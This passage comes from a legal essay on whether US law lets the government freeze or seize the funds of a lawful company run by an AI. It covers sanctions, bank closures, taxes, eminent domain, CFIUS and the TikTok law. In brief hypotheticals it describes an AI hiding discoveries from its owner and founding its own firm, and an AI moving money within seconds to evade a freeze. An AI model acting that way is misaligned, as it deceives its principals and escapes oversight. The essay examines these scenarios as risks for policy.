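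The pools ran on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many independent computers. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change or delete the pool contracts. Six users sued OFAC, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled for them. Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep other people out. Nobody could keep anyone out of these pools, and even the North Koreans could keep using them despite the sanctions.

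The government replied that OFAC's definition of property includes contracts and services. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and a user of the pools had no other party to contract with. He read "service" to mean human effort and said the programs were only tools. The trial judge had compared them to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett rejected the comparison because a vending machine, unlike the programs, has an owner who can unplug it.

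An AI-run firm is much more like the vending machine, because its owner, cloud provider or developer can usually switch off the AI, and the firm's money is held in bank accounts under its own name. That money is property on any definition, so *Van Loon* would not stop OFAC from blocking it.

The decision is more useful to the firm as an example of how to read IEEPA. The Fifth Circuit gave "property" the ordinary meaning it had in 1977, when Congress passed the statute, and did not read "any" as broadening it. Another court could read "any interest" the same way, although the Fifth Circuit left that question open. Judge Willett acknowledged that leaving uncontrollable technology outside the reach of sanctions was a real problem, but thought that only Congress could fix it.

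The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025. The next month a Texas judge ruled that they had been unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them. Prosecutors had more success against the people involved. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, the offence in section 1960, but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges. If an AI-run firm had an absent owner, prosecutors might have nobody comparable to charge.

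### Whether an AI can be designated

OFAC might try to designate the AI agent as well as the company. Its rules let it designate a "person", which means an individual or an entity. An entity is a partnership, association, trust, joint venture, corporation, group, subgroup or other organisation. An AI agent is not an individual in the usual legal sense, and a single program is not obviously an organisation. Calling the agent a foreign "national" would be harder still, since countries do not generally give nationality to software.

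Tornado Cash is the closest precedent here too. OFAC described it as an entity organised through a "decentralized autonomous organization", a group whose members can vote on certain matters if they hold a particular crypto token. The trial judge accepted that this was an entity, and the Fifth Circuit took no position. The theory might work for an AI governed by a community of developers and users, but not for the example firm's agent, which has one owner who never gives it instructions.

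The sanctions list also includes things that are not persons, and Boyle reports that OFAC added 73 ships and 6 aircraft in 2019. OFAC generally lists a ship because a sanctioned person has an interest in it. For the same reason, it could probably list a copy of an AI model that belonged to a sanctioned foreign laboratory. Listing the copy would make it risky for Americans to use, but would not give the laboratory an interest in the profits of an American firm that had used it.

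The Treasury does not seem to have said whether it could designate an AI agent, and there appears to be no scholarship on the question. Lawyers have been more concerned with agents that break sanctions by accident. *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) discusses the risks to American businesses whose agents pay people under sanctions. Civil liability is strict, so a business can be liable even if it did not know what its agent was doing.

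Designating the AI would add little in any case. OFAC can list the company directly if the legal conditions are met, because the company is already an entity with a name and bank accounts. Listing an AI might be worthwhile if the same system ran hundreds of companies and officials wanted to reach all of them. But banks would have to find out which AI ran each customer, and a company can replace its model and keep operating, as Andon Market has done.

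### Whether emergency powers should reach this far

Critics of IEEPA think presidents already use it too freely. Boyle found that it was the sole or main authority for 65 of the 71 national emergencies declared between 1976 and 2021, and that these emergencies lasted nearly a decade on average. Sanctions can be devastating for an American, because nobody in the country may employ them or rent them a home without permission. One participant in the early designations after the September 11 attacks later admitted that "we were so forward leaning we almost fell on our face". Garad Jama, a naturalised citizen, spent nine months on the sanctions list after the attacks. OFAC did not answer his requests for relief until he sued, and it eventually removed him for lack of evidence.

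Boyle proposes that each new use of IEEPA should need congressional approval within 90 days, and that the government should need a warrant to freeze an American's property. Boyle also suggests that Congress consider allowing sanctions on Americans only after a conviction for a related crime, which would put the example firm beyond IEEPA. The Brennan Center cited Boyle's report in its Supreme Court brief in the tariff case. A post on Notice & Comment, a Yale law blog, argues that emergency statutes have been "radically extended and domesticated" under Presidents Trump and Biden. Using IEEPA against an American company because an AI runs it would take that trend further.

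The argument for keeping IEEPA's powers broad is that nobody can predict what the next emergency will be. In 1977 Congress rejected a fixed time limit on IEEPA emergencies so that presidents could respond to "unforeseen contingencies", and a dangerous AI with a fortune is a fair example. More recently, a Senate committee exempted almost all IEEPA emergencies from a bill that would have required Congress to approve emergencies within 30 days. Even a Just Security article that calls for reform treats sanctions as a critical tool for situations that do not warrant military force. Speed also matters because an AI that learned of a coming freeze could start moving money within seconds.

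The need for speed is a good argument for a short freeze but a poor one for a freeze that can last for years. Boyle's proposal would let the government hold the money briefly while it applied for a warrant, which would deal with most of the risk that the AI might move it first. The need for flexibility is a much stronger argument when the threat is foreign, because presidents have to deal with other governments and cannot always wait for Congress. It does not justify treating a domestic company as foreign. If a President could freeze a furniture seller's assets because it has customers in Canada, the President could also freeze a newspaper's assets because it has subscribers there.

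### Foreign, mixed and wholly domestic firms

IEEPA would probably already cover a foreign AI-run firm, including an American company with a foreign parent, if there were a valid emergency and an order that described the firm. The tariff ruling does not change this. The firm could argue that the threat did not come from abroad, or that OFAC had acted arbitrarily, but it would probably lose.

A mixed firm is an American company with some foreign investors, lenders or suppliers. The government could block the foreigners' shares, loans and fees without much difficulty. To freeze the whole company, it would need courts to apply the broad reading of "interest" that they accepted for charities accused of funding terrorism. It would have a reasonable chance of success if a foreign investor owned 40% of the company and chose the AI's goals, but a poor chance if the only foreigners were customers.

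IEEPA lets the President block property only if there is a foreign interest in it, so a wholly domestic firm should win a challenge to a freeze, however dangerous its AI may be. The President could still issue the order, and the banks would almost certainly obey it at once. The example firm would then have to ask a judge to lift the freeze, and it would have no money to pay for its computing until the judge ruled.

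## Government powers over property that need no wrongdoing

Several American laws let officials take over or take away property whose owner has done nothing wrong. Regulators close failing banks, the President can make a foreign buyer sell an American company, the IRS collects tax on honest profits, and a state can take a farm to build a road. Some of these laws apply because of a status, such as a bank's poor financial condition. This is consistent with the argument that the example firm's money is out of reach, which includes "a special status" among the existing legal grounds for freezing or seizing property. But that argument fails if the firm has one of those statuses.

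### Closing a bank

A bank's shareholders can lose everything in a day even if nobody has broken the law. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion. The next day, state regulators closed the bank, citing inadequate liquidity and insolvency, and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. A receiver takes over the bank's assets and the powers of its managers and shareholders. It pays depositors ahead of most other creditors, and shareholders get whatever is left, which is usually nothing.

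The agency that chartered a bank normally decides when to close it, and no judge has to approve first. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court ruled that regulators could take over a California savings association before holding a hearing, partly because such drastic steps had a long history in banking. The bank can sue afterwards, generally within 30 days.

Regulators may close a bank that is in an unsafe or unsound condition to do business, even if it can still pay its debts. The example firm is only a bank's customer, so this power does not apply to it. If it were an insured bank, regulators who thought its AI reckless might well be able to take it over on that ground.

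The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, created a similar power, called orderly liquidation, over large financial companies that are not banks. For most companies, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC must each recommend using it by a two-thirds vote. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, must then find that the company is in default or in danger of it, and that its failure would seriously harm financial stability. If the company objects, a federal judge in Washington has 24 hours to rule, and the government wins automatically if the judge misses the deadline. The FDIC then winds the company up, with shareholders last in line for payment. The government appears never to have used this power.

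The example firm meets none of the main conditions. A company generally counts as financial only if at least 85% of its revenue comes from financial activities, and this one sells goods. If its AI switched to trading shares, the firm would still be solvent, and the failure of a $400 million company would not destabilize the financial system.

Another part of the same Act lets the Federal Reserve restrict the business of a financial company that poses a "grave threat" to financial stability and, as a last resort, make it sell assets. Two-thirds of a council of regulators must agree. The power covers bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets and other financial companies under Federal Reserve supervision, even if they are solvent and law-abiding. Congress has therefore accepted, though only for finance, that a company can be too dangerous to keep everything it owns. The company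 keeps the proceeds of any sale.

### Taxes on money the firm keeps

Taxation needs no wrong at all, and the federal government already takes 21% of a corporation's profits. The example firm has paid that tax, but a less familiar one might still apply to it. The accumulated earnings tax is a 20% charge on corporations that hoard profits to spare their shareholders the tax on dividends:

accumulated earnings tax = 20% × (the year's after-tax profit − dividends − profit the business reasonably needs to keep)

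Suppose the firm makes $100 million this year and pays $21 million in ordinary corporate tax. It pays no dividends, and its existing $400 million already covers everything the business could reasonably need. The extra tax then applies to all of the remaining $79 million and comes to $15.8 million.

The IRS has to show that the company kept the money at least partly to avoid tax on its shareholders. The law presumes this purpose if a company has kept more than it needs, and the company then has to prove otherwise, so the IRS may not need direct proof of an AI's purpose. In *United States v. Donruss Co.* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against a bubble-gum maker that had a single shareholder and paid no dividends over seven profitable years, holding that avoiding tax need only be one of the company's purposes. The example firm looks much like Donruss, so it may owe more tax despite its claim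 to have paid everything it owes.

Even so, the tax applies to each year's profits and would take little of the accumulated $400 million. An AI can also avoid it by spending on a new warehouse or more computing power, which counts as a reasonable need if the plans are specific and the business can use what it buys. The tax therefore does little to restrain an AI that reinvests everything. It works best as pressure to pay dividends. If the firm paid its $79 million to the owner, the owner would owe at most about $19 million in federal tax, and the rest would be under human control.

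A related tax depends only on who owns a corporation and where its income comes from. A corporation is a personal holding company if five or fewer people own more than half of it and at least 60% of its income, with some adjustments, comes from sources such as interest and dividends. It then owes 20% of the income it does not distribute, whatever its purpose. The example firm already meets the ownership test, and it would meet the income test if its AI closed the shop and its income came from bond interest instead.

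A taxpayer can normally contest a bill in the Tax Court before paying it, but a jeopardy assessment lets the IRS demand the tax at once and take money from bank accounts without the usual wait. The IRS can use one if it reasonably believes that the taxpayer is about to hide or move its property, or is becoming insolvent. IRS lawyers must approve the assessment in writing, and the taxpayer can get a prompt review by a federal judge. A related procedure covers tax on the current year's income before the year is over.

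An AI that could empty its accounts in seconds might worry the IRS more than a human would, although the ability to move money is not evidence of a plan to do so. The IRS can take only the tax it believes is due, which might be $21 million for a firm that had made $100 million so far this year.

Congress could pass a heavier tax. A tax on income would be fairly safe from constitutional challenge, but a tax on the $400 million itself might count as a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court left open how that rule applies to taxes on wealth.

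### Eminent domain

Eminent domain is the government's power to take property for public use, regardless of the owner's conduct. A legislature authorises the taking, an agency usually goes to court to carry it out, and the government must pay just compensation, which normally means market value. Courts interpret "public use" broadly. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take homes for a private redevelopment project because the city expected economic benefits. Keeping a fortune away from a dangerous AI would probably count as a public use.

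The trouble is that the market value of cash is the same amount of cash:

| | The firm's money |
|---|---|
| Before the taking | $400 million |
| The government takes | −$400 million |
| The government pays compensation | +$400 million |
| After the taking | $400 million |

Thomas Cooley, a leading nineteenth-century American writer on constitutional law, observed that taking money and repaying it in money amounts to a forced loan. If the government took the $400 million and repaid it a month later, the firm would be short of cash for that month but entitled to interest, about $1.7 million at 5% a year. The government must pay even when the property it takes is money. In *Webb's Fabulous Pharmacies v. Beckwith* (1980) the Supreme Court held that a Florida county had taken private property when it kept over $100,000 of interest on a fund that a court was holding for creditors.

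Taking the whole company would achieve more. If buyers would pay $600 million for the example firm, $400 million for its cash and $200 million for the business, the government would pay the owner that amount and get a company with $400 million in the bank, for a net cost of $200 million. It could then dismiss the AI, cutting it off from the money without making the owner poorer. No general federal statute appears to let officials condemn a company's shares in this way, so Congress would have to authorise it.

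The state can sometimes destroy lawful property without paying for it. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that let the state make landowners cut down red cedars near apple orchards, because the trees carried a disease that was harmless to cedars but ruined apples. Miller had planted ornamental trees and done nothing wrong, but he received only $100 towards the cost of felling them. A legislature could cite *Miller* in support of a law requiring owners to shut down a dangerous AI without compensation. The case is much weaker authority for confiscating an AI-run firm's money, because a diseased cedar endangers orchards whoever owns it, while the money would be harmless once someone else controlled it.

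### Why the President needs a statute

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the main reason to expect that a President who tried to freeze or seize property without a suitable statute would fail. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared a weapons shortage and ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies had committed no offence. They kept title to the mills, and their presidents continued to run them for the government.

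The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave it to him. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power in labour disputes. Black also rejected the government's argument that the President could act as commander in chief, writing that keeping factories running at home was a job for lawmakers.

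Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence. It sorts presidential acts into three groups:

- The President is strongest when acting with Congress's approval.
- If Congress has been silent, the President is in a "zone of twilight", where the answer may depend on events.
- The President is weakest when acting against Congress's wishes, and can then rely only on powers that the Constitution gives to the President alone.

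Seizing the example firm's money without a statute would probably belong in the last group. Congress allowed property to be frozen under IEEPA only where there is a foreign interest, and ignoring that condition looks like defying Congress. The government would reply that Congress has never considered rich AI-run firms and so has been silent. Huang (2026) argues in *Breaking the Black Box* that courts now tend to place presidential acts in the zone of twilight without much inquiry, and then defer. But that criticism concerns sanctions, where the government at least has a statute to interpret. The government had no statute in *Youngstown*, and the Court ruled against it in the middle of a war.

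### Forced sales after foreign investment reviews

Congress has passed statutes that let the President separate a lawful company from its owner, but only when the owner or buyer is foreign. The oldest still in regular use is section 721 of the Defense Production Act. It authorizes the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, to review deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business. Since 2018, CFIUS has also reviewed some smaller investments in companies that hold sensitive technology or personal data.

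CFIUS has 45 days to review a deal and usually up to 45 more to investigate it. It often agrees to conditions, such as keeping data in the United States. If that fails, the President can block the deal, or undo it years later if the parties never cleared it with CFIUS. The President needs credible evidence that the foreign buyer might do something that threatens national security. Courts cannot review that finding, but the buyer has some procedural rights. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a company owned by two Chinese nationals should have seen the unclassified evidence against it before losing its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon.

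An owner can make a large profit on a forced sale. The Chinese company Beijing Kunlun Tech bought the dating app Grindr in two stages for about $245 million. CFIUS then pressed it to sell, apparently because of what the app's data could reveal about Americans, and Kunlun sold in 2020 for about $608 million.

CFIUS has no power over the example firm because no foreigner owns it or is trying to buy it. Moving its ownership offshore might not change that. As we saw, a Marshall Islands parent would probably bring the firm within IEEPA, but the CFIUS rules do not treat a company as foreign if it can show that US nationals ultimately own most of it.

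### The TikTok law

The dispute over TikTok provides the nearest model for a law that targets a lawful business because of what it is. The app's American operator, TikTok Inc., is a California company, but its ultimate parent was ByteDance, which is subject to Chinese law. According to the Supreme Court in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), that law requires ByteDance to assist China's intelligence work and give the Chinese government access to the private data it holds. American officials feared that China could collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users or secretly change what they saw.

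In August 2020, President Trump used IEEPA to prohibit certain dealings with ByteDance, but federal courts blocked the prohibitions because they went beyond the statute. He also used the CFIUS statute to order ByteDance to give up the property that supported TikTok in the United States. ByteDance sued, and the Biden administration spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a security agreement instead.

One of ByteDance's offers is directly relevant to controlling AI. The draft agreement would have let the government temporarily shut TikTok down in some circumstances, a power TikTok called a "kill switch". Officials rejected the agreement partly because they could not use the switch based on their own assessment of the danger, and because they doubted they could tell what was happening inside the company.

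Congress then passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. The Act forbids app stores and hosting companies to help distribute, maintain or update a covered app, but it does not freeze or seize ByteDance's money. Violators face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. For TikTok's 170 million users, the theoretical maximum is $850 billion, which gave Apple and Google a strong reason to comply.

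The Act names ByteDance and TikTok directly. It can also cover another company if three conditions hold:

- The company runs a platform where users share content, with more than a million monthly users.
- A foreign adversary such as China controls it, for which a 20% stake can be enough.
- The President determines, after public notice and a report to Congress, that the app is a significant threat to national security.

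The ban begins 270 days after an app comes under the Act, unless its owner completes a "qualified divestiture". The President must determine that this sale ends the foreign adversary's control and rules out any continuing operational relationship, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. The Act does not require proof that the company, its owner or China has misused anything.

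### What the courts decided about TikTok

The D.C. Circuit (2024), the appeals court that decided *Ralls*, upheld the law that December. Its answers to two of TikTok's arguments matter most for an AI-run firm.

TikTok argued that the Act was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial. The Constitution forbids these. The court assumed without deciding that the ban protects companies, and it agreed that the Act singled TikTok out, so the case turned on whether the Act was a punishment. It applied three tests:

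- The historical test compares the law with traditional legislative punishments, which include confiscating property. The court called the Act's requirement "a sale, not a confiscation" and compared it to rules that keep companies out of certain lines of business. TikTok could also return to the market at any time by completing a sale.
- The functional test looks for a purpose other than punishment. The court found one in preventing future harm.
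- The motivational test looks for clear evidence that Congress meant to punish. The court found nothing close to it.

TikTok also argued that the Act took its property without compensation, because it would make the American business worthless. The court answered that a regulation counts as an automatic taking only if it removes all economically beneficial use of the property. ByteDance could still sell the brand, the user base and much of the code. Any bar on selling the algorithm came from Chinese export rules, and China should not be able to defeat an American law by making compliance harder.

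The Supreme Court reviewed only the free-speech question and upheld the Act without dissent on 17 January 2025. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but used a fairly lenient standard, because Congress's concern about data had nothing to do with what people said on the app. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to get such information. The justices thought that a reasonable prediction based on substantial evidence was enough, even if China had not yet used TikTok in this way. They stressed that the ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate analysis.

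The two rulings give Congress considerable room to act on a danger before any harm occurs. The example firm would be easier to regulate than TikTok in one respect, because selling furniture is not speech, and courts uphold ordinary economic laws that have any rational basis. But the TikTok rulings depend heavily on foreign control. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan, who wrote separately in the D.C. Circuit, traced limits on foreign control of American communications back to the Radio Act of 1912. He also cited a recent decision that let regulators cut off China Telecom's American business without waiting for the risk to materialise. A law against domestic AI-run firms would lack that history, though deposit insurance law shows that the government can take over a lawful company for reasons other than foreign control.

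The form of the law would also matter. If Congress passed an act giving the example firm's $400 million to the Treasury, the firm could argue that Congress had confiscated a named company's property without a trial or payment. The lack of payment alone would give it a strong case. An act that required the firm to replace its AI, then let it keep operating, would be much more like the TikTok law.

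### What happened to TikTok

The Act took effect on 19 January 2025 with no sale agreed. ByteDance briefly took the app offline, then restored it after President-elect Trump promised more time. The Act allows one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the President certifies to Congress that a sale is making progress. *Executive Order 14352* (Trump, 2025) lists four orders that together delayed enforcement until December, then adds a delay of 120 days from 25 September. The Department of Justice told Apple in a letter that the company had committed no violation, and it gave up claims the government might have had against Apple.

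Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, objected that the reasoning in such letters lets a President nullify an act of Congress in foreign affairs whenever it is inconvenient. That worry seems fair, because under *Youngstown* a President cannot seize a business without a statute, and it would be odd if a President could cancel a statute that Congress had passed to restrain a business. The episode shows that a status-based trigger in a law on AI-run firms would work only if the official responsible for it reliably enforced it.

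The sale closed in January 2026. The American app is now run by a new joint venture in which the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each hold 15%. ByteDance owns 19.9%, just under the Act's 20% threshold. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), nearly a third was to go to affiliates of existing ByteDance investors. Vice President JD Vance valued the deal at about $14 billion. *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon, 2026) calls that surprisingly low for such a large audience.

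The price makes more sense given what ByteDance kept. It still owns the recommendation algorithm, which the joint venture retrains on American data, and TikTok's global business still handles advertising and online shopping in the United States. Gordon cites a Bloomberg report that the venture may pay ByteDance up to half of its American profits as a licence fee. ByteDance has therefore kept much of the business's value, as the law allowed, and may also have kept some of the influence that the law was supposed to end.

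The government maintains that the separation is real. In July, the Justice Department's legal advisers concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) that ByteDance no longer "owns" the American app, reasoning that owning a company means having a controlling stake. The opinion took many of its facts from a letter by the joint venture's lawyer. In August, the White House budget office withdrew its ban on TikTok on government devices (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*).

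Two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors have challenged the deal in the D.C. Circuit. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Sued Over Sale of TikTok's US Entity* reports their argument that ByteDance's continuing role defeats the law's purpose. The Justice Department replied in June that they had sued too late and lacked standing, meaning that the deal had not harmed them in a way that lets them sue (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Says Timing, Lack Of Injury Doom TikTok Deal Challenge*). If the court agrees, it may never decide whether the deal separated TikTok from ByteDance enough to satisfy the law.

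### Control and value

Some government powers that require no wrongdoing both change who controls property and make its owner poorer, while a few do only one of these.

| Power | Wrong needed? | Foreign link needed? | Effect on the owner's wealth | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank closure or orderly liquidation | No | No | Shareholders usually lose everything, mostly because the company was already failing | Passes to a receiver |
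| CFIUS order | No | Yes | Owner keeps the sale price | Passes to a buyer |
| TikTok law | No | Yes | Owner keeps the sale price, which may be low | Passes to a buyer |
| Accumulated earnings tax | No crime, but a purpose of avoiding tax, which the law may presume | No | Falls by up to 20% of the year's after-tax profit | None |
| Jeopardy assessment | No, but tax must be due | No | Falls by the tax due | None |
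| Eminent domain over cash | No | No | None | None once the government has paid |
| Eminent domain over a company | No | No | None, if the price is fair | Passes to the government |

If officials fear what an AI might do with $400 million, they need to stop the AI from directing the money, and they can do that without making the human owner poorer. A 20% tax would still leave the AI with $320 million, enough for most of the things that might worry anyone. Confiscating everything would stop the AI, but it would also ruin an owner who had broken no law, and the Constitution would probably require the government to compensate the owner.

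The TikTok model would need changing, though, because it removes an owner, and the example firm's owner is harmless. A forced sale to another passive owner would leave the same AI in charge. A test based on shareholdings would also miss the problem, since the AI owns no shares. A better order would require the owner to put a human in charge, or let a court appoint a manager, as Italian judges can for companies that have helped others commit crimes. If the firm had no owner, officials would also have to find someone to give the order to.

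There are two good objections to relying on control alone. An owner who kept the money could spend it on another AI-run firm the next day, so an order covering only one company might achieve very little. Changing control also tends to be slow. The TikTok sale closed 21 months after Congress passed the Act, so a law that replaced the AI would probably need a short freeze to hold the money until a human took over.

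## Whether an AI's inability to own property supplies a trigger

An AI system cannot own anything under current law, which suggests a way to reach the example firm's money without accusing anyone of wrongdoing:

1. An AI cannot own property.
2. So whatever an AI holds has no owner.
3. Property without an owner passes to the state.
4. So the state may take whatever an AI holds.

If this argument worked, officials could freeze or seize a firm's wealth without an offence, an unpaid debt or a foreign shareholder. They would not have to pay compensation either, because there would be no owner to compensate.

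The first premise is sound, but the second has problems. On the first, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) report in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that wherever the law has addressed the question, it classes AI systems as objects, which cannot hold rights.

### The company owns the money

The example firm's $400 million belongs to the company, and the AI only decides how to spend it, so the AI's inability to own property does not leave the money without an owner. Companies have owned property in their own right for centuries. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, dates the modern practice to 1602, when the Dutch East India Company became a legal person.

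If the company's human owner died, the company would still own the money, and the owner's heirs would inherit the shares. If the owner left no will and no close relatives, the shares would generally go to the state. As sole shareholder, the state could then replace the AI and pay itself a dividend. A state could therefore acquire an AI-run firm without alleging any wrongdoing, but only if the owner died without heirs, and it could acquire a human-run firm in the same way.

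An LLC with no members looks more like ownerless property. The model statute dissolves such a company after 90 days, but Fagan (2026) points out in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that the founders may be able to opt out, because this rule is not on the statute's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change. New York's statute expressly lets the agreement replace its own 180-day limit. If the company continues, it still owns its money. If it dissolves, it must pay its creditors and distribute the rest to whoever holds the financial rights. A member who withdraws usually keeps those rights, so a human may still be entitled to the money.

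British law comes closer to supporting the argument. When a company dissolves with money left in its accounts, the money passes to the Crown under a rule called *bona vacantia*, Latin for ownerless goods. But until the company dissolves, it owns its money, even if an AI runs the business.

### Who takes property that has no owner

The third premise is also doubtful, because ownerless property often goes to a private person. The Roman jurist Gaius wrote that it belongs to the first person to take it, and American courts still apply versions of that rule. Fagan, a law professor, works out how the old rules might apply to an AI that has escaped from its owner.

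In Fagan's main example, a company called Parent, Inc. builds a program called Orphan AI to search patent databases for gaps between existing inventions. Parent tells it to make a profit. Orphan AI finds some valuable gaps, does not tell Parent about them, and sets up a company, Orphan, Inc., which uses them to sell medical diagnostic software. The example assumes a change in the law, since Fagan thinks that today an AI probably could not form a lasting company without humans.

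Fagan would give Orphan, Inc. to Parent under the doctrine of accession, by which the owner of one thing also owns whatever is closely connected to it. For example, the owner of a cow owns its calf, and the owner of a fund usually owns the interest it earns. Fagan admits that an AI fits none of the traditional cases neatly. Unlike a calf, which needs its mother, Orphan AI could run indefinitely without Parent. The philosopher David Hume suggested that a thing's separate existence might be a reason to treat it as the more important part of a combination, which would favour Orphan. Fagan settles the question on economic grounds, arguing that companies would invest less in useful AI if they could not keep what it earned. That reason is weaker when the company never expected the AI to start a business, but Parent would at least be an owner that can be taxed and sued.

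If nobody can trace the AI to its creator, Fagan would decide who owns it by where it runs. If it runs on a private server that only one firm uses, Fagan would still apply accession and give it to that firm. If it runs in the cloud, Fagan would treat it like a wild animal, which belongs to whoever captures it first. For encrypted software, capture could mean being the first to gain decrypted access. Amazon would not own an AI merely because it ran on Amazon's servers.

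An owner who loses something has not necessarily abandoned it, and courts generally want evidence that the owner meant to give it up before they treat it as abandoned. A $20 bill on a restaurant floor normally goes to the finder, but a wallet that a customer put down and forgot stays with the restaurant, which may eventually keep it. Fagan would give abandoned property to the owner of the premises, although the more usual rule favours the first taker.

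| Situation | Who takes the property |
|---|---|
| A known company's AI creates a business | The company, by accession |
| An untraceable AI runs on one firm's private server | That firm, by accession |
| An untraceable AI runs in the cloud | The first person to take control of it |
| An owner deliberately abandons goods | Usually the first taker |
| A bank account is inactive for years | The state, which holds the money for its owner |
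| A person dies with no will and no heirs | The state |
| A British company dissolves with money left over | The Crown |

American states most commonly receive property that seems to have no owner through inactive bank accounts. Banks must hand over accounts that customers have not touched for a set period, typically three to five years, but the customers can usually claim the money back. The example firm's accounts are not inactive, because the AI uses them every day. Its shares are more exposed, because many states apply similar rules to shares whose owner has lost touch. If a passive owner ignored every letter for years, the state might end up holding the company. A single reply would normally prevent this. The company would also have to report that its owner was missing, and at the example firm the AI would be responsible for doing so.

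Fagan rejects making the government the default owner of untraceable AI, because the government would not control the AI until someone captured it and, without rivals, would have little reason to hurry. Fagan would rather offer bounties for capturing harmful systems. This argument is reasonable for encrypted software, but it does not apply to money in a bank, which the government can secure by sending the bank an order. The obstacle to taking the example firm's money is the lack of a legal ground.

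### What state bans on AI personhood say about property

Several states have passed laws declaring that an AI cannot be a legal person. These laws confirm the first premise but not the others, and none creates a power to freeze or seize anything.

Idaho passed the first law against AI personhood in 2022, providing that artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", "shall not be granted personhood". *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts that the sponsor warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The sponsor does not seem to have been concerned about rich companies. According to Forrest and Caravello in *The Personhood Predicament*, a podcast from the law firm Paul Weiss, the law also states that it does not revoke the status of corporations and other entities recognised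 before July 2022. Companies formed since then should also keep their legal status, because the ban does not mention companies.

Utah followed with *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Code, 2024), which forbids any governmental entity to grant legal personhood to an AI or recognise it in one. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood to include the rights of companies as well as those of humans, so a Utah court could not let an AI own a bank account by treating it as a kind of corporation. But the ban does not settle who owns money that an AI manages. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged the ban for other reasons, and its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) asked a Utah court to hold the law vague and unconstitutional.

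AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists four states with bans, adding North Dakota and Tennessee. Tennessee's 2026 law excludes AI, software and machines from the general definition of a person. North Dakota's inclusion is doubtful because its legislators removed the ban before passing the bill, leaving only a definition of "person". The original version, which Liebman quotes, would also have denied personhood to corporations. That would have helped the ownerless-property argument far more than any ban on AI personhood, since a company that is not a person may not be able to own its money. It would also have cast doubt on whether any other company in the state could own property.

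The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* covers property in the most detail. Under the bill, an AI could not own, control or hold title to property of any kind, including financial accounts and digital assets. Everything an AI generates or manages would instead belong to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation", and that person can be a company. The example firm operates its AI, so it would most likely own the $400 million, as it does now. The words could also describe the human owner or the AI's developer, and the bill does not rank them. A court would probably be skeptical of a developer that claimed the whole fortune because it had built the model. In any case, the money would not go to the state. Meeker's *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement* reports that the legislature's budget analysts expected the bill to have no direct fiscal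 effect.

The bill could still create legal problems for an AI-run firm. It would void any appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager, and an owner who failed to supervise an AI could be negligent. The example firm's passive owner might well be negligent, but only someone who has suffered harm has a negligence claim, and the firm has harmed nobody.

The bill may never become law. It had its third committee hearing on 13 November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025). By June 2026 Caravello was calling it "seemingly dead". It will lapse at the end of 2026 unless legislators pass it first.

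In the newest proposal, Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to confirm that an AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The bill targets people who use AI to carry out crimes (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). These aims do not concern ownership, and the example firm's owner has not used the AI to commit a crime.

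Hoel and Aguirre, who predicted that AI-run firms would break rules whenever that was profitable, object that bans on AI personhood do not cover an ordinary company run by software. They are right about the laws in force, because the company is already a legal person and the AI does not need to be one. Forrest and Caravello discuss a company whose only asset is an AI model, and Caravello thinks Ohio's ban on AI managers would cover this case, since a human would have to hold the post. But that human could approve whatever the AI suggested. Delaware already requires every director of a corporation to be human, but a director can still be as passive as the example firm's owner.

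### A wallet that only an AI can open

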